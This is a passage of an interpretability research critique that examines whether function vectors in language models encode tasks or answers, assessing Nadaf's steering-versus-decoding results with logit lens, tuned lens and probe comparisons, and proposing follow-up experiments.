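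| Task | Top tokens | Original | Top 100 tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| French translation | meaningless fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |

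For antonyms and French, vectors rebuilt from only the top 100 tokens had almost no effect, so the original vectors must contain something besides a push toward those tokens. For capitals, a vector built only to promote the right words kept most of the effect, although its accuracy varied by 18.5 points between runs. "Name the capital" is therefore one of the less convincing examples of a pure instruction in GPT-J. The reconstruction was also imprecise. Matching every token's probability exactly should almost completely determine the vector's direction, yet the last column shows that the reconstructed vector for capitals lost about two thirds of the original's accuracy.

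### Twelve tasks in six models

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf tested function vectors on a larger scale, with six models and 12 tasks. The models were the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The tasks included antonyms, capitals, translation into Spanish, plurals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Each task had eight templates. Those for capitals included "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

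Nadaf did not select attention heads. The vector is a mean difference over 15 questions:

v = (average activation with five worked examples before the question) − (average activation for the question alone)

Nadaf added it to new questions without examples, tried many layers and strengths, and counted a task as steerable if accuracy reached 0.10. A task was decodable if, at some layer, the logit lens ranked the first token of the right answer among its top ten for at least a tenth of the questions. One task, reversing the sentiment of a phrase, had a different decoding test. The 12 tasks and six models give 72 cases:

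| | Decodable | Not decodable |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerable** | 58 | 10 |
| **Not steerable** | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf found cases where steering worked but the lens could not decode the answer. These were more common than the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. In the most striking case, capitals in the base Llama model, a vector added at layer 4 of 32 gave an accuracy of 0.88 with the best template, while the lens score was at most 0.056 at any layer.

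The vectors' own top tokens were also uninformative. Even for past tenses, plurals and Spanish, where steering exceeded 0.90, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Averaged over tasks, only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The first-letter task was a partial exception, because about 82% of the top tokens in the base Llama model were single characters. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions instead of answers.

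Nadaf presents the incoherent tokens as replicating Todd and colleagues' earlier GPT-J study, but that study found fitting words for most tasks. The two studies used different models, and the GPT-J vectors contained only the output of ten selected heads, whereas Nadaf's contain every difference between a prompt with examples and one without. Mean differences can have fitting top tokens. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the top token of a mean difference for surprise in a Gemma model was "wow", although the top token of one for date-related programming in a Qwen model was "negotiations".

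### What the ten cases have in common

The steering scores and the lens scores come from different runs of the model. Nadaf measured steering with the vector added, but applied the logit lens to the question alone, without the vector or any examples. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, so it is unlikely to show an answer that the unsteered model does not give.

This may account for seven of the ten cases that were steerable but not decodable, in which the unsteered model answered at most 9% of the questions correctly (8% for capitals in the base Llama model). The other three cases are all first-letter tasks, on which the unsteered models answered 17% to 41% correctly. For these tasks, the lens test used the token "A" without a leading space, but after "The first letter of apple is" a model would normally write the token that includes the space.

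Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, a fairer comparison. For capitals in the base Llama model, the highest score at any later layer was 0.078. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vector works through attention or the MLPs without leaving a visible trace. But if the steered model's next token is the right capital 88% of the time, the lens output at the last layer must be correct at least that often. One possible explanation is that the capital was not the next token, because Nadaf let the model write up to five tokens and used the lens to check only the first. Nadaf may also have checked for the wrong version of the token, or the code may have mishandled the last activation.

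In the chat version of Mistral, steering raised the lens score for colours from 0.012 to 0.918, as expected if the model's next token was the right colour. Nadaf infers that function vectors rewrite activations in Mistral but redirect computation in Llama and Gemma. However, the low scores at Llama's last layer remain unexplained, so the contrast could also come from how the models split words into tokens.

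It is also unclear whether these vectors specify the task. Every template contains a keyword that does so already, such as "capital" in "The capital of France is". The vector might only make the model answer immediately in a single word, as in the worked examples. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) shows that a vector can improve how a model ranks possible answers without making it generate the right one. On two sets of questions about images, adding a "context" vector increased the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first by 10 and 14 percentage points. But the model generated that answer on only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts until the researchers added a second "readout" vector. The GPT-J experiments are better evidence that a vector can specify the task itself, because most of their prompts did not name it.

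The steerability threshold of 0.10 accuracy is also low. The unsteered model already reached it in 42 of the 72 cases, so a vector with no effect would have passed in those cases. This doesn't affect the result for capitals in Llama, where the improvement was large, but it makes the 58 cases in the top-left cell less informative.

### The three cases that were only decodable

Nadaf states that steering accuracy equalled or exceeded the lens score for every task on every model. The three cases that were decodable but not steerable contradict this, since by definition their lens score is above 0.10 and their steering accuracy is below it. In the detailed results, the lens score is higher than steering accuracy in 12 of the 72 cases, including Spanish in the base Mistral model, where the lens score is 1.000 and steering accuracy is 0.92.

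Six of the 12 cases come from the sentiment task, which explains part of the conflict. Its decoding test checks only whether an activation leans towards negative or positive words, so guessing scores 0.5, yet the threshold was still 0.10. The base Mistral model therefore counts as decodable with a score of 0.417, which is worse than guessing. The other six cases use the ordinary test, and all come from Mistral. In spelling words backwards, the base model had a lens score of 0.138 and a steering accuracy of 0.08. This gap is small but enough to rule out a universal claim.

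In the text, Nadaf also names sentiment in the chat version of Mistral as one of the three. But in the detailed results, that case has a steering accuracy of 0.16, which is above the threshold, while spelling backwards has 0.06. The total of three is right if the second Mistral case is spelling backwards.

### A tuned lens that cannot rotate

Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which multiplies each entry of the activation by its own learned number and adds an offset. It made the answer decodable in only one of 14 cases, the first-letter task in the chat version of Llama, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128.

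There are 14 cases here instead of 10 because this check uses a different classification. It counts 56 of the 72 cases as decodable with the logit lens, compared with 61 in the main table. The sentiment task is probably part of the reason. The main table counts it as decodable in the chat version of Gemma, but Nadaf lists it among the gaps that the tuned lens failed to close. That task doesn't explain every change in the counts for individual models.

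The restriction to separate entries is a serious limitation because a lens that only rescales entries cannot move information from one to another. In the example with Paris and Tokyo, the third entry identifies the country before the later layer has computed anything. A full matrix could read off the right answer by copying that entry into the "Paris" logit and its negative into the "Tokyo" logit. The restriction makes a failure to find the answer weaker evidence, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because the lens can detect fewer patterns.

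### An MLP probe and eight colours

Nadaf next trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units to predict the answer's first token from the activation for the bare question. The probe was tested on questions whose inputs it had never seen. A second probe learned randomly reassigned answers as a control task. An answer counted as decodable if the real probe's top-ten score was at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the control's. Five of the ten cases from the main table passed:

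| Case | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Categories, Llama base | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| First letters, Llama chat | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| First letters, Gemma chat | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Capitals, Mistral chat | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |

Another summary in the study also lists five cases that only the MLP probe could decode, but one of the five seems to be different. This summary puts first letters in the chat version of Llama in a separate group for the tuned lens. It appears to replace them with capitalising words in the base Mistral model, the one case that was neither steerable nor decodable, because the MLP probe passed both thresholds there.

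The control was most useful on the object-colour task. The MLP probe scored 0.82 to 0.88 in all six models and would have passed every time without a control, but the control probes scored 0.88 to 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists all of them nearly always has the right one in its top ten.

The control prevented six false positives, but it doesn't show that colour information is absent. If listing every colour scores about 0.9, even a perfect probe could barely do better. Colours make up three of the five cases that Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder. Scoring only the top answer would have made the test informative.

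The MLP probe is also a poor test for the fourth case, synonyms, because most answers occur only once. The probe learns its output weights from scratch, so it cannot learn to produce a word that was never an answer in training. Past tenses in Mistral have the same problem, and there the logit lens scored 1.000 and the MLP probe 0.000. That leaves only first letters in the base Llama model, where the MLP probe scored 0.331 and the control 0.309.

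The five positive results are also uncertain. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, so each test set held only 12 to 19 distinct inputs, each repeated in eight templates. The 0.118 for capitals in Mistral corresponds to about two countries. The control may have been too easy to beat. The description suggests that it drew answers evenly from the list of possible labels. If so, the real probe could gain accuracy by guessing common categories such as "animal", while the control had no such advantage.

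Nadaf used the logit lens, the lens with separate scaling and the MLP probe, but did not train an ordinary linear probe with a full weight matrix. In the Paris and Tokyo example, the country lies along a single direction, yet before the later layer the first two decoders fail and an MLP probe would succeed. The five successes therefore show that the bare questions' activations contained some information about the answers in a form that the unembedding doesn't read. They don't establish the abstract's claim that the information was encoded nonlinearly.

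### Why lens scores still predicted steering

Billa found that lens scores predict steering, and Nadaf found steering without a lens score. The two studies differ in almost every part of the experiment:

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Prompts with one answer minus prompts with other answers | Questions with examples minus the same questions alone |
| Best layer | Late, such as 22 to 24 of 26 | On average, about a third to half of the way through |
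| Success | One chosen answer becomes more probable | The model gives the right answer to each question |
| Logit lens | Right token ranks first | Right token is in the top ten |
| Main tasks | Choices between two answers | Tasks with many possible answers |

The choice of contrast probably matters most. Suppose an activation is roughly the sum of parts for the question, the task and the answer. In Billa's contrast, both groups of prompts have the same task, so the task part cancels and the difference between answers remains. In Nadaf's, both groups have the same questions, so the question part cancels, leaving the task, the format of the examples and an average over many answers. Billa's vector should point towards a token if the model has computed the answer by that layer, but there is no reason to expect this of Nadaf's.

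The effects of depth fit this explanation. An answer direction works best near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change it, whereas an instruction presumably needs later layers to carry it out. Billa also tested refusal, which is not a single-token answer, and found that the refusal direction already steered well from layer 8 of a 16-layer chat model.

The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. Without the sentiment task, lens score and steering accuracy are positively rank-correlated in all six models in Nadaf's detailed results, from 0.30 for the base Gemma model to 0.85 for the base Llama model. With only 11 tasks per model, the lower values could be due to chance. A positive correlation is compatible with a few tasks, such as capitals, steering far better than their lens scores suggest.

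Nadaf's results, like Billa's lens scores, may partly reflect how well the model can already do the task. Nadaf found that accuracy without steering correlated with accuracy after steering at 0.73 to 0.87.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which difference matters, a researcher could build both kinds of vector for the same task in the same model. For capitals, one vector would come from prompts with and without worked examples, and the other from prompts whose answer is "Paris" and prompts whose answer is "London". The researcher would add each vector at every layer, on prompts that contain a country but don't mention capitals, and record the accuracy and the probability of "Paris". They would also need to apply the logit lens to both steered and unsteered runs, counting every version of the answer token.

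If the contrast explains the conflict, the two vectors should behave differently even at the same layer and on the same measure. The examples vector should raise accuracy when added early, and the Paris vector should raise the probability of "Paris" when added late, whatever the country. If depth explains the conflict, both vectors should steer without fitting top tokens when added early, but only with them when added late.

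Gupta proposes a further test, though without results so far. It removes from a steering vector v everything that the unembedding reads for a chosen set of tokens. If the rows of a matrix A are the unembedding vectors for those tokens, adjusted for the final normalisation, the remaining vector is

v⊥ = v − A⁺Av

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. For small steps, v⊥ has no direct effect on the logits of the chosen tokens and can change them only through later layers. The test compares its effect on behaviour with that of the full vector:

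ρ = (effect of v⊥) / (effect of v)

Gupta designed the test for deception, with words like "lie" and "honest" as the chosen tokens. If the tokens were names of capitals instead, a ρ near 1 would show that a function vector does not need its direct effect on those names to steer the model. A low ρ would be harder to interpret, because later layers might also use the part that was removed. Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much of the lost effect comes from shortening the vector.

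The test would be most informative for the GPT-J vector for capitals, which steers well and has capitals as its top tokens. Nadaf's vectors have few answer words among their top tokens, so removing those words might barely change the vectors.

The Jacobian lens is also worth trying on function vectors. But *an exploration of the j lens* explains that its averaging is meant to cancel effects specific to one context. The lens might therefore show that a vector promotes capitals in general, but not which capital it will produce for a given country.

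The experiment should also include the missing linear probe, with a full weight matrix and the same training data as the MLP probe. Naming the colours of objects would be a suitable task if scoring counted only the top answer, because the same few colours recur in the training and test sets. If the linear probe matched the MLP probe where the logit lens fails, the answer would be linearly encoded but not output-aligned.
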